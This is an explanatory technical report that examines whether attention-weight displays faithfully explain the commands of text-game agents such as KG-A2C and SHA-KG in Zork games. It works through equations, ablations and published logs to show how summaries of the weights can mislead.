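# Attention weights as explanations of what text-game agents rely on

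## Text games, knowledge graphs and attention weights

A text game, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game in which the player reads descriptions of a place and types commands to act in it. Researchers train programs, called agents, to play these games. Some agents use attention, a component that computes a weight for each piece of the input and mixes the pieces in proportion to their weights. The weights are easy to print, and some research groups have printed them as explanations of why an agent chose a command, such as that it took the egg because the weight on the egg was high. Such an explanation may be right, but it is a claim about cause and effect, and nobody can confirm it by looking at the weights alone.

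### One step of Zork I

*Zork I*, which the company Infocom published in the early 1980s, sends the player through a labyrinth to collect treasures, with points for each treasure and for some moves along the way. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht (2020), in *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces*, trained an agent called KG-A2C on it and printed a log of its play. Four commands into the log, the agent has walked to a forest path, climbed a tree and tried to open a bird's nest. It then receives four texts:

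| Text component | Content at this step |
| --- | --- |
| Room description | The player is about ten feet up a tree, beside a small nest that holds a large jewelled egg |
| Inventory | The player carries nothing |
| Game feedback | The nest is already open |
| Last action | open nest |

The agent also receives the score, which is 0. It outputs the command "take egg". At the next step, the feedback is "Taken.", the egg is listed in the inventory instead of the room description, and the score is 5.

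The game prints only the feedback. The researchers' software gets the room description and the inventory by issuing "look" and "inventory" and then restoring the game, so the extra commands use up no moves. As a result, the texts often repeat one another. When the agent first climbed the tree, the feedback matched the room description word for word, including the mention of the egg, so the agent could have learned about the egg from either text.

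### What the agent cannot see, and the graph it keeps

Formally, a text game is a partially observable Markov decision process. The game has a hidden state (where everything is, which doors are locked), each command may change that state, and the agent receives a reward and an observation that reveals only part of the state. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes an example in a *Zork I* log from a different agent. The player picks up a brass lantern in the living room, climbs down through a trap door, and reads only that it is pitch black and that a monster is likely to eat them. The next command is "turn on lantern". The inventory still lists the lantern, which gives the agent a clue, but if the player had left it upstairs, none of the current texts would have mentioned it.

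An agent therefore needs a memory, and many agents use a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (egg, in, nest) or (kitchen, down, cellar). Things and places are the nodes of the graph, and relations are the links between them. Knowledge graphs suit these games because, as *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) points out, most of the text the games print describes either a property of a thing or a relation between two things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the text as mainly reflecting the present and the graph as recording the history. Its agent, SHA-KG, was an early example of one presented with displays of attention over both text and graph.

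KG-A2C builds its graph with an off-the-shelf program that extracts facts from sentences, plus a few rules. It picks out nouns and adjectives in the text, tries "examine" on each, and keeps the words the game accepts. It links carried objects to a node called "you" and other objects to the current room. When the player goes down from the kitchen to the cellar, the graph gains the triple (kitchen, down, cellar). The result is rough. The eight "interactive objects" that the log lists for the tree include "large" and "all" as well as the nest and the egg.

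### Jericho and commands built from templates

Most of the agents relevant to this report play through Jericho, open-source software by Hausknecht and colleagues that connects learning agents to games written for people. Its games range from *Zork* and other Infocom titles to newer horror and comedy games by hobbyists. Jericho passes the game's text to the agent and uses the game's points as the reward. It can also find valid actions, which are commands that change the game's state. To find them, it saves the game, tries a candidate command, checks whether any object in the game world has changed, and restores the saved position.

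If an agent could type any four words from a 700-word vocabulary, it would have 700⁴, or about 240 billion, possible commands, which is far too many. Jericho reduces the number by extracting each game's command templates, such as "take ___" or "put ___ in ___", which have at most two blanks. With 200 templates and 700 words, there are 200 × 700 × 700, or about 98 million, possible commands. *Zork I* has 237 templates and 697 words, which gives about 115 million. By one rough estimate, perhaps a hundred commands have any effect at a given moment.

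KG-A2C narrows the choice further with a graph mask, a rule that lets it fill a blank only with words already in its knowledge graph, apart from occasional random additions. The graph therefore affects the command both by supplying one of the vectors that feed the decision and by filtering the vocabulary. Attention weights describe only the first effect, and a word that the mask has removed cannot appear in the command whatever those weights are.

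Agents of this period played poorly. In the 2019 tests, the best of four agents collected an average of 10.7 per cent of the available points, and KG-A2C later averaged 34 points out of 350 on *Zork I*.

### How attention weights arise

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave attention its now familiar form in a system that translated English into French. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) hⱼ for each English word. Before it produces the next French word, it compares each hⱼ with its own current internal vector and computes a score eⱼ for the match. Two lines of arithmetic follow:

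αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)]

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

The first line is the softmax. It makes every score positive and divides by the total, so the attention weights αⱼ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The second line is a weighted sum, and its result c goes to the rest of the network.

Suppose an agent reads three texts, each boiled down to a vector of two numbers, and its scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. (The figures are invented.)

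| Input | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room description | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0) | (0.067, 0) |
| Inventory | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.489) |
| Game feedback | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) | (0.090, 0.090) |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1 | | (0.157, 0.579) |

The room description has by far the largest weight but adds the least to the sum, because its vector is small. A trained network can produce the same pattern. A picture of the weights shows the fourth column but not the last two.

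Bahdanau and colleagues themselves drew such pictures as grids, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. The bright squares mostly ran along the diagonal and jumped where the two languages order their words differently, so that "zone" lined up with "Area". They took the grid to show which source words the network had treated as important. A bilingual reader has some independent idea of which words correspond in a translation, but there is no similar reference for matching a command like "take egg" to a part of the screen.

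Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) applied the method to graphs in *Graph Attention Networks*. To update the egg's node, the network multiplies the vectors of the egg and of every node linked to it by the same learned matrix. It scores each neighbour against the egg, counting the egg as one of its own neighbours, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The network then takes the weighted sum of the neighbours' multiplied vectors and applies a simple nonlinear function to get the egg's new vector. It usually runs several copies of this procedure in parallel, each with its own learned numbers, and joins their outputs. A second layer repeats the process on the updated vectors, so information can reach the egg from two links away.

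A weight of 0.7 from the nest to the egg thus means that the nest supplies 0.7 of the mixture from which the network makes the egg's new vector. The weight describes how two nodes combine, well before the agent chooses a command. Veličković and colleagues claimed only that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability".

### From vectors to a command

The agent uses its final vector to compute a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible command. KG-A2C does this in stages, computing a probability for each template and then, given the template, a probability for each word that could fill the blank. During training, the agent plays the game repeatedly. When a command brings more reward than another part of the network predicted, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters to make that command more likely in similar situations. When it brings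 less, the procedure makes the command less likely. The procedure adjusts the parameters behind the attention scores along with all the others, and nothing in it favours attention weights that a human reader would find informative.

In the log from the tree, just before the agent took the egg, its policy gave the template "west" the highest probability, 0.347. "Open" had 0.182 and "take" only 0.045. Among the object words, "small" had the highest probability, 0.213, and "egg" had 0.068. If those object figures apply after "take", the command "take egg" had a probability of about 0.003. The agent evidently draws its command at random from the policy instead of always picking the most likely one. The agent therefore took the egg partly by chance, and it is more useful to ask what raised or lowered the probability of taking it.

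### Weight, cause and conviction

A reader who sees a tall bar over "room description" next to the command "take egg" can easily confuse three questions: where the attention weight was high, what would have changed the command, and whether the picture is convincing. The first can be answered from the network's attention weights, but the second requires an experiment on the agent and the third requires a survey of people.

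The invented example can be carried one step further to show how far weight and cause can part. Let the agent choose between "west" and "take egg". Multiply the first number in the summed vector by 5 to get a score for "west", do the same with the second number for "take egg", and put the two scores through a softmax. "Take egg" then has a probability of 0.89. Now replace the room description's vector with zeros, leaving the weights as they are. The probability of "take egg" moves to 0.92. Restore it and replace the inventory's vector with zeros instead, and the probability drops to 0.42. The input with a weight of 0.665 shifted the policy by about 0.03, and the input with a weight of 0.245 shifted it by 0.47. (In a real agent a new text would usually change the scores too, so the weights would move as well, which makes the effect harder still to guess from the display.)

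Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible explanations, which people find convincing, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The terms were already in use (they trace "faithful interpretability" to 1985), but Jacovi and Goldberg objected that researchers often measured one property and reported the other. Their main rule is that people's opinions of an explanation can only measure plausibility, because people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation.

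An explanation can also be useful without describing the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misdescribes the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) accordingly treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as separate from the other two properties.

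Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, describe an attention mechanism that points to the facts in the agent's graph "that most influenced the choice of actions", which is a claim about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued, using attention as their example, that "inherent" interpretability is only a claim until someone tests it. They also thought that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, so they proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than giving it a pass or fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts that graded view. For a text-game agent, this means that attention weights could be a good guide to what the agent relies on in rooms with one obvious object and a poor one in a fight.

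A few months later, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found their own definition incomplete. They looked at systems in which one part selects some words and a second part decides from those words alone. The highlighted words are faithful by construction, because the second part receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg then trained a separate classifier to guess the system's decision from the positions of the highlights, without seeing the words. On one two-class task, where guessing gives 50 per cent, it reached 59.7 and 62.8 per cent for two such systems and 52.2 for a third, so the pattern of highlighting carried some information about the decision. They say this does not prove that the second part used that information, only that nothing in the design prevents it. They therefore proposed aligned faithfulness, which requires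 the causal account to be accurate and also to fit what people will read into it. Someone who sees "egg" highlighted will probably suppose that the agent was after treasure, but an attention weight on a node doesn't show that.

Readers of an attention display usually want to know whether the agent relied on the input with the high weight. An agent relies on an input if changing that input changes its action probabilities. A command that matches the display is not enough to establish reliance. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the same point about language models that write out an intermediate structure before deciding. The decision may match the structure perfectly and still come from a shortcut that agrees with it, so the test is to alter the structure and check whether the decision changes accordingly.

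Reliance in this sense is specific to one trained agent and one kind of change. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht retrained their agent on *Zork I* without a knowledge graph, and it ended at about the same score, 34 points. This shows that an agent can reach that score without a graph, but not whether the original agent, trained with a graph, relied on it. Repetition in the input can also hide reliance. If the egg appears in both the room description and the feedback, deleting it from one may change nothing because the other still supplies it. An experimenter who tried only that deletion would wrongly conclude that the egg was irrelevant.

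In the *Zork I* log, the egg moves from the room description to the inventory between two consecutive steps, but the printed probability of the object word "egg" stays at 0.068. This hints that the choice of object depended little on which of the two texts mentioned the egg. The evidence is weak because several inputs changed at once and the log has inconsistencies (one list of templates contains "down" twice, with different probabilities). A proper test would hold the game at one of these steps, remove the egg from every text and from the graph, and compare the policies with and without it. The graph mask would need to stay fixed so that the word "egg" remained available.

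## SHA-KG: an agent that weighs parts of the text and parts of the graph

SHA-KG (Stacked Hierarchical Attention with Knowledge Graphs) is a modified version of KG-A2C, an agent that turns its texts, its graph and the score into vectors and joins them end to end before choosing a command. Xu and colleagues thought that this made poor use of what text and graph each offer, and that a single graph blurred different kinds of facts together. They split the graph into parts and replaced the joining with two rounds of attention, one over the texts and one over the parts of the graph. They later displayed the weights from both rounds as an account of the agent's "reasoning".

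### Four texts and four sub-graphs

SHA-KG takes the usual four texts as input: room description, inventory, game feedback and last action. Each text has its own encoder, a gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU is a small network that processes a text piece by piece, updating one vector at each step. The four encoders produce four vectors of 100 numbers each.

Because the encoders are separate, the vector for the inventory contains nothing from the current room description. But each vector may contain information from earlier steps. In KG-A2C, Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht start each encoder from the state in which it finished the previous step. Xu and colleagues built their published code on KG-A2C's, and they don't mention changing this in their paper. If SHA-KG works the same way, the weight on "room description" applies partly to rooms the player has already left.

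Fixed rules divide the graph into four sub-graphs. Xu and colleagues illustrate them with a scene from "ztuu" (*Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*), in which the player, disguised as a monster called a grue, attends a convention of grues:

| Sub-graph | Period covered | Some of its nodes in the Convention Hall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections between visited rooms | Present and past | changing room, souvenir stand, tunnel |
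| Objects in the current room | Present only | grues, trash chute, hat, shoes |
| Objects in the inventory | Present only | sword, mask, glasses |
| Facts not linked to "you" | Present and past | souvenir stand, tunnel, popcorn, postcards |

The popcorn and postcards are back at the souvenir stand, where the player saw them earlier. Together, the sub-graphs make up the full graph. They overlap because links between rooms appear in both the first and the last row. The agent also takes the full graph as a separate input, with its own graph attention network.

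### Two rounds of attention

Attention needs a query, a vector against which the network compares the inputs. For the first round, SHA-KG makes the query from the full graph and the score. Call the full graph's vector g and the score's vector s (the score written in binary digits). In the equations below, every W is a grid of learned numbers and every c a list of learned numbers. The numbering follows the paper, with simpler symbols:

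(3) q = W₀[g, s] + c₀

The square brackets mean that g and s stand end to end, and q has 100 numbers. Now let x₁ to x₄ be the vectors of the four texts. The network combines each with the query, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

(5) hᵢ = tanh(W₁xᵢ + W₂q + c₁)

(4) αᵢ = softmax of (W₃hᵢ + c₂) across the four texts

The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The attention described so far gave each input a single weight. Here, each αᵢ is a list of 100 weights, one for every position in the text's vector, and the softmax runs separately at each position. At position 12 the room description might get 0.7 and the inventory 0.1, and at position 13 these weights might be reversed. The positions have no names, and training doesn't give them meanings that a person could look up.

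The network then multiplies each text vector by its weights, position by position (written ⊙), and adds the results to the query:

(6) r = q + α₁⊙x₁ + α₂⊙x₂ + α₃⊙x₃ + α₄⊙x₄

This vector r is the query for the second round. A further learned layer first shortens it to 50 numbers, giving r′. Let y₁ to y₄ be the vectors of the four sub-graphs, each made by its own graph attention network and each 50 numbers long:

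(8) kⱼ = tanh(W₄yⱼ + W₅r′ + c₃)

(7) βⱼ = softmax of (W₆kⱼ + c₄) across the four sub-graphs

(9) v = r′ + β₁⊙y₁ + β₂⊙y₂ + β₃⊙y₃ + β₄⊙y₄

Each sub-graph gets 50 weights. The same kind of decoder as in KG-A2C then turns the final vector v into a command. Across both rounds, the agent computes 400 weights over texts and 200 over sub-graphs for each command it chooses.

SHA-KG learns from rewards as already described for KG-A2C, and three further penalties shape its policy during training. One keeps the policy varied, one pushes the template probabilities towards the templates in Jericho's list of valid actions, and one pushes the object probabilities towards the objects in the full graph. KG-A2C failed to score at all when Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht trained it without the template and object penalties and without access to the list.

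### Scores

Xu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 20 games, for a million steps each, and averaged the scores of five runs. They compared SHA-KG with KG-A2C and three other agents. NAIL follows hand-written rules, DRRN chooses from a list of valid actions instead of composing commands, and TDQN fills in templates without a graph. SHA-KG had the best score in 8 games and tied for the best in another 7. A selection gives an idea of the range:

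| Game | KG-A2C | SHA-KG | Best of the other three | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| detective | 207.9 | 308.0 | 197.8 (DRRN) | 360 |
| sorcerer | 5.8 | 29.4 | 20.8 (DRRN) | 400 |
| ztuu | 9.2 | 25.2 | 21.6 (DRRN) | 100 |
| zork1 | 34 | 34.5 | 32.6 (DRRN) | 350 |
| ludicorp | 17.8 | 17.8 | 13.8 (DRRN) | 150 |
| acorncourt | 0.3 | 1.6 | 10 (DRRN) | 30 |
| zork3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 (NAIL) | 7 |

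SHA-KG never scored below KG-A2C, which is a good result for a change to how an agent combines its inputs, but it still played badly. It collected more than half of the available points in only three of the 20 games, and in *Zork I* it beat KG-A2C by half a point. The commands that a display explains are therefore often not sensible, and a tidy explanation for one should arouse some suspicion.

### What the ablations test

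An ablation removes a component, trains the agent again without it and compares the scores. Xu and colleagues ran two sets, each on five games. In the first set they changed the attention:

- Without the first round, the query came from the texts and the score, and the agent attended only to sub-graphs. This variant did well in some games, including "reverb" and "zork1", and failed in others. Where it did well, it also learned faster.
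- Without the second round, the agent attended only to texts and had no sub-graphs. It learned somewhat more slowly in some games, such as "zork1".
- With one weight per text and per sub-graph, instead of 100 and 50, the learning curves resembled those of the full agent but ended somewhat lower.

In the second set, Xu and colleagues changed the sub-graphs. One variant merged the room's objects with the carried ones, another mixed past facts into both of those sub-graphs, and a third removed all history. The effects differed from game to game, and they concluded that no single kind of information contributed most.

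These experiments support the claim that the two rounds of attention help an agent learn to score. Like the retraining of KG-A2C without its graph, they don't show what drove any particular command, because each variant is a new agent with new parameters. In "zork1", for example, the variant without the first round did well, but the full agent might still depend heavily on its text weights, since it was trained with them and its policy may have come to rely on them. Conversely, a component that is necessary for training may have no influence on most of the finished agent's commands.

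The variant with single weights would have needed no summary of its weights, because it had only eight, four for the texts and four for the sub-graphs. Xu and colleagues chose the version with 600 weights for its somewhat higher score, and then had to find a way to reduce those weights to something people could read.

### The display for "lower implement"

Their main example comes from the souvenir stand in "ztuu", where the items on sale include a candy bar called a Multi-Implementeers. The agent has just entered the command "lower implement", which made the player pick up the candy bar, score a point and put it down again. It now enters the same command a second time and scores another point. Xu and colleagues print these numbers beside the texts:

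| Input | Content at this step | Displayed value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Room description | Stand with snacks on the counter; a Multi-Implementeers is in view | 0.358 |
| Inventory | A Forever Gores (another candy bar) and a brass lantern | 0.131 |
| Game feedback | The player took the Multi-Implementeers, gained a point and dropped it | 0.273 |
| Last action | lower implement | 0.238 |
| Sub-graph: room connections | Souvenir stand, lobby, tunnel and other places | 0.236 |
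| Sub-graph: objects in the room | Implementeers, popcorn, postcards and others | 0.259 |
| Sub-graph: inventory | You, gores, brass | 0.254 |
| Sub-graph: facts not linked to "you" | Left out of the picture for lack of space | 0.250 |

Their reading goes as follows. The agent focuses mostly on the room description, then on the feedback and then on the last action, and all three contain "implement". Among the sub-graphs, the one for objects in the room has the highest value, so the agent concentrates on those objects. Putting the two together, it selects "lower implement" and earns a reward. The picture also highlights in yellow the three nodes in each sub-graph that have the highest weights inside the graph attention networks. Xu and colleagues describe these highlights as narrowing down the objects "softly", although they add that the networks' main job is to produce the graph vectors.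 (How far anyone can read such node weights as importance is a separate problem. In this picture, the inventory sub-graph has only three nodes, so highlighting the top three marks all of them.)

This reading has some support, since the inventory has the lowest value of the four texts and is the only one that does not mention the candy bar. Someone who knew the game and saw the command would probably have guessed a similar ranking.

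The displayed values, however, are calculated from attention weights and are not the weights themselves. Xu and colleagues added up the 25 largest of each text's 100 weights and the 25 largest of each sub-graph's 50 weights. They then applied another softmax to the four sums in each group, which is why each group adds up to about 1. If two inputs in the same group have displayed values d₁ and d₂, their sums therefore differ by ln(d₁/d₂). For the room description and the inventory, this is ln(0.358/0.131), or about 1.0. Spread over 25 weights, that is an average difference of 0.04 per weight, although the displayed values differ by a factor of almost three.

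The same calculation casts much more doubt on the differences between the sub-graphs. The values 0.259 and 0.254 correspond to sums that differ by about 0.02, or less than 0.001 per weight. Even the largest gap, between 0.259 and 0.236, amounts to less than 0.004 per weight. The claim that the agent will "focus more" on objects in the room than on carried ones is based on that difference. The difference could still matter if the vectors were large in the right places, but the display contains no information about them.

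Taking only the largest weights can also hide a real difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were only two texts. The first gets a weight of 0.9 at 30 of 100 positions and 0.1 at the other 70, and the second gets the remainder. The second text then has an average weight of 0.66 and the first 0.34. But the 25 largest weights for each text are all 0.9, so both sums are 22.5 and the display shows a tie. Xu and colleagues tried other ways of summarising the weights, including adding them all up, and kept this one because they found that it could "best interpret the processes". This is a test of plausibility, because they chose the summary whose results made the most sense to them. It is therefore less surprising that the published example makes sense.

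Suppose we nevertheless accept the ranking. At least three accounts of the command would fit it:

- The agent found the candy bar in the room description and decided to pick it up and drop it.
- It repeated its last command because the feedback reported a point.
- It had learned during training that this command pays at this place and this score, and would have entered it whatever the texts contained.

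An experimenter could begin to separate these by deleting the candy bar from the room description while leaving the feedback unchanged, or by replacing the last action with "north". Xu and colleagues report no such test. They conclude that the example shows how the reasoning process leads to rewarded actions, but this conclusion depends on one case in which the display, the command and the reward fit together.

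### Whole texts, words and regions of an image

By 2020, researchers already disputed whether attention weights explain anything when the input is text. Xu and colleagues acknowledged this but answered that the dispute concerned weights on single words, while SHA-KG weighs whole components. They considered this closer to attention over regions or channels (separate layers of image features) in image-processing networks. They regarded that kind of attention as proven to be useful for interpretation, and cited two studies of agents that play from images.

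There is a reasonable argument for the comparison. When a recurrent network reads a sentence, its vector for "egg" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on that vector partly reflects those words too. When whole texts have separate encoders, the inventory's vector depends only on the inventory, apart from anything the encoder may carry over from earlier steps, so it is at least clear what a weight on that vector refers to.

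That addresses what the weight belongs to, but not whether changing the input would change the command. Weights on whole texts are also hard to interpret because the texts repeat one another, as the three mentions of "implement" illustrate, and because a high weight on a paragraph doesn't show which part of it mattered. The cited results, whatever they established about images, came from other networks with other inputs. Someone would have to run the corresponding tests on SHA-KG to find out whether they hold there.

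Reviewers at the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper by Xu and colleagues were divided. One thought the mechanism worked well because it distributed attention "correctly" between room descriptions and inventory. This judgment again concerns plausibility, because it compares the weights with the reviewer's own idea of what mattered. Another reviewer objected that highlighting a few weights could not support claims about "reasoning", and suggested presenting them as pointers to likely places in the text or graph where the action originated. That reviewer called this faithful interpretability "at most", but by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition even faithful interpretability would need evidence. The summary review asked for more analysis of what the model does, "beyond just attention values which are questionable".

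In their reply, which NeurIPS published alongside the reviews, the authors promised to discuss the controversy and cite the relevant papers. The sceptical reviewer had asked for clearer evidence of reasoning and wanted to see which nodes "light up" during a decision, so the authors also introduced the picture with the yellow nodes, which shows the weights in more detail.

### The query that bypasses the weights

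The equations reveal a more basic problem with the display, one that would remain even if it showed all 600 weights. Equation 6 adds the query q to the weighted texts, and equation 9 adds the resulting vector to the weighted sub-graphs. If M stands for the learned layer that shortens r to 50 numbers (leaving out its constant term), substituting one equation into the other gives:

v = Mq + M(α₁⊙x₁ + … + α₄⊙x₄) + (β₁⊙y₁ + … + β₄⊙y₄)

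The decoder receives a sum of three terms. The display summarises the attention weights in the second and third. The first term, Mq, comes from the full graph and the score. No attention weight multiplies it, so the full graph and the score feed into every command regardless of how the network distributes its attention.

Some invented numbers for a single position in equation 6 show what this can do:

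| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query (full graph and score) | 3.0 | none | 3.00 |
| Room description | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Inventory | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Game feedback | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Last action | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | 1 | 3.10 |

The room description ranks first by these weights. Setting its value to zero while holding the weights fixed changes the sum from 3.10 to 3.02, while halving the query changes it to 1.60. The weights add up to 1 whether the texts supply most of the sum or almost none of it, so we can use them to rank the texts against one another but not to measure how much the texts matter together.

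The architecture allows the query to be large enough to outweigh the texts. A GRU that starts from zeros always produces numbers between −1 and 1, and a weighted average of four such numbers stays in that range. The query comes from a plain linear layer, which has no such limit. Whether the query does outweigh the texts in a trained SHA-KG would have to be measured, and Xu and colleagues do not report the sizes of the three terms.

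The full graph also contains every fact in the four sub-graphs, so each of those facts can affect the decision through both a weighted input and an unweighted one. If the inventory sub-graph had a weight of zero at every position, the agent could still respond to the sword in the player's hand, because the triple (you, have, sword) is in the full graph. Much of the text also reaches the agent through the full graph, because the software updates the graph from the current texts before the agent chooses. In the souvenir stand, the sentence about the Multi-Implementeers produces a node in the full graph, and that node contributes to the query even if the room description's own weights are tiny. A low weight on an input is therefore poor evidence that the agent did not use the information in it.

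The score is also passed on without an attention weight, so it has no bar in the display. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht included it in KG-A2C to help the agent track its progress. Most things in these games happen the same way every time, so an agent can learn a good deal from the score about where it is in a familiar sequence of moves. An agent that had learned what to do at 14 points could act on the score with very little help from the texts, and its display would look like that of an agent that had relied on them.

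Adding the query back in is a common design, and Xu and colleagues adopted it so that the agent could refine its query over several steps. It doesn't interfere with playing the game. However, the eight displayed values are shares within only two of the decision's three parts, so it is a mistake to read them as shares of the whole decision.

### What the graph mask rules out

The full graph influences the command again after the network has computed v. Like KG-A2C, SHA-KG filters the object words through a graph mask, which it builds from the full graph.

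Suppose that, without a mask, the object words for the template "take ___" would have probabilities of 0.5 for "lantern", 0.3 for "implement" and 0.2 for "gores". If the graph contains no lantern, the mask removes that word, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely object is now "implement". The vector v is the same in both cases, and so is every attention weight. A reader who wanted to know why the agent chose the candy bar would find nothing in the display about the missing lantern. (In practice, deleting the lantern from the graph would also change g, and with it the query and the weights. An experimenter who wants to isolate the mask has to change the list of permitted words and leave the graph's vector alone.)

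The mask matters most when the graph-building software makes a mistake. If the software fails to extract an object from the room description, the agent cannot name that object, even if the text encoder has represented it well and the room description has by far the highest weight. Someone studying the display might conclude that the agent saw the object and preferred something else. The mask also allows objects that are elsewhere, because the full graph keeps old facts. In the Convention Hall, for example, the agent can still name the popcorn it left at the souvenir stand.

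Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht retrained KG-A2C without the mask on 28 games and found large effects in both directions. The agent scored 207.9 with the mask and 141 without it in "detective", and 9.2 with it and 5 without it in "ztuu". But it scored only 1 with the mask and 29.2 without it in "deephome", and 5.8 with it and 16.8 without it in "sorcerer". By their count the mask helped in ten games and hurt in six, although their table shows nine and seven. This comparison is also an ablation. It shows that the mask can change how an agent plays, but it doesn't measure the mask's part in any single command, because the mask affects what the agent tries during training as well as what it can name afterwards.

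The sceptical reviewer asked for the same comparison with SHA-KG, since without it nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the new way of representing the game. Xu and colleagues replied that all the graph-based agents built their masks from the full graph, and that they had kept KG-A2C's method to make the comparison fair. That is a good reason when comparing the two agents, because both had a mask, but it leaves the mask's effect on SHA-KG's own commands unmeasured. One of those commands was "lower implement", which the agent could enter only because the candy bar was already in its graph.

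## SHA-KG's published attention values, read step by step

The "lower implement" display covers a single decision. In a supplement to the paper, Xu and colleagues logged the agent's first 15 steps in each of "zork1" and "ztuu". For each step, the log gives the four texts, the facts newly extracted from them, the command, the reward, and the attention weights summarised in nine ways. The log lets us see how much a display depends on how the weights are summarised, and whether the pattern in the published example holds at other steps.

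The log contains displayed values, not the 600 underlying weights. The average weights, ratios and counts below are calculated from these displayed values and do not appear in the supplement. The log rounds to three decimals, so the last digit of a calculated figure may be slightly off.

### Nine displays of the same weights

At the first step of "zork1", the player stands in a field west of a white house, carrying nothing, and the agent enters "west". These are seven of the nine summaries for the texts, with the calculated averages in the last row:

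| Summary | Room description | Inventory | Game feedback | Last action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest weight | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.213 |
| Mean of all 100 | 0.320 | 0.205 | 0.267 | 0.208 |
| Mean of the 25 largest | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.316 | 0.172 |
| Sum of the 10 largest | 0.497 | 0.007 | 0.493 | 0.003 |
| Sum of the 25 largest (the paper's choice) | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
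| Sum of the 50 largest | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Sum of all 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| *Calculated average weight, no softmax* | *0.51* | *0.07* | *0.33* | *0.08* |

A reader who saw only the mean of all 100 weights would report a mild preference for the room description, while one who saw only the sum would conclude that the agent ignored everything else. The inventory ties for the largest single weight, although its text says only that the player is carrying nothing.

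All seven displays start from the same weights and, like the published one, end with a softmax over four numbers, one for each text. Let a₁ be the average of the description's 25 largest weights and a₃ the same average for the feedback. In the display of means, the description's value divided by the feedback's is exp(a₁ − a₃). In the display of sums, this ratio is exp(25 × (a₁ − a₃)), because the sum of 25 weights is 25 times their average.

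The logged values fit this. The means give a₁ − a₃ = ln(0.342/0.316), or about 0.079. Multiplying by 25 gives about 2, so the predicted ratio is about e², or 7. The logged sums, 0.881 and 0.119, have a ratio of 7.4, which matches within rounding. With all 100 weights, the averages differ by 0.18 and the sums by 18, so the ratio is in the tens of millions and the display shows 1.000 and 0.000.

The same method recovers the average weights. A text with displayed mean dᵢ has an average weight of ln dᵢ + C, where C is the same for all four texts. The four weights add up to 1 at every position, so their averages do too, which fixes C at about 1.65. The average weights are then 0.51, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08.

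This calculation assumes that the softmax runs across the four texts, as the equations indicate. Xu and colleagues' drawing of the network supports this assumption, because its example weights come in groups of four that add up to 1. The log also rules out the obvious alternative, a softmax across the 100 positions within each text. With that softmax, every text would have an average weight of 0.01, and the display of means would show 0.250 for all four texts at every step.

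The averages thus already summed to 1, and the second softmax distorted them. Displaying means makes the texts' weights look too similar. Even if one text had a weight of 1 at every position and the others had 0, the display would show 0.475 for that text and 0.175 for each of the others. Displaying sums exaggerates the differences. With the paper's summary, one text has a displayed value above 0.9 at 24 of the 30 logged steps, which looks like almost exclusive attention. At the first step of "zork1", a text with 0.33 of the average weight appears as 0.119, and one with 0.07 appears as zero.

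### When the order changes too

The mean and the sum of the same number of weights always rank the texts in the same order. Changing the number of weights can change the order. At step 6 of "zork1", the player reaches a forest path with a large tree, and the agent enters "up":

| Summary | Room description | Game feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the 10 largest | 0.415 | 0.511 |
| Sum of the 25 largest | 0.294 | 0.706 |
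| Sum of the 50 largest | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| Sum of all 100 | 0.932 | 0.068 |

The feedback is well ahead if we compare the 25 largest weights, but the description is ahead if we compare the 50 largest. The feedback's 25 largest weights average about 0.035 more than the description's, and its next 25 average about 0.085 less. Over all 100 positions, the averages are close, at 0.36 and 0.38. We can't tell from the log whether the largest weights or the middling ones matter more, because that depends on the numbers in the text vectors that they multiply.

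At step 7 of "ztuu", the inventory ranks first by its largest weight, the last action by its 10 largest, and the room description by its 25 largest. A researcher could defend any of the three as what the agent "focused on" when it entered "east".

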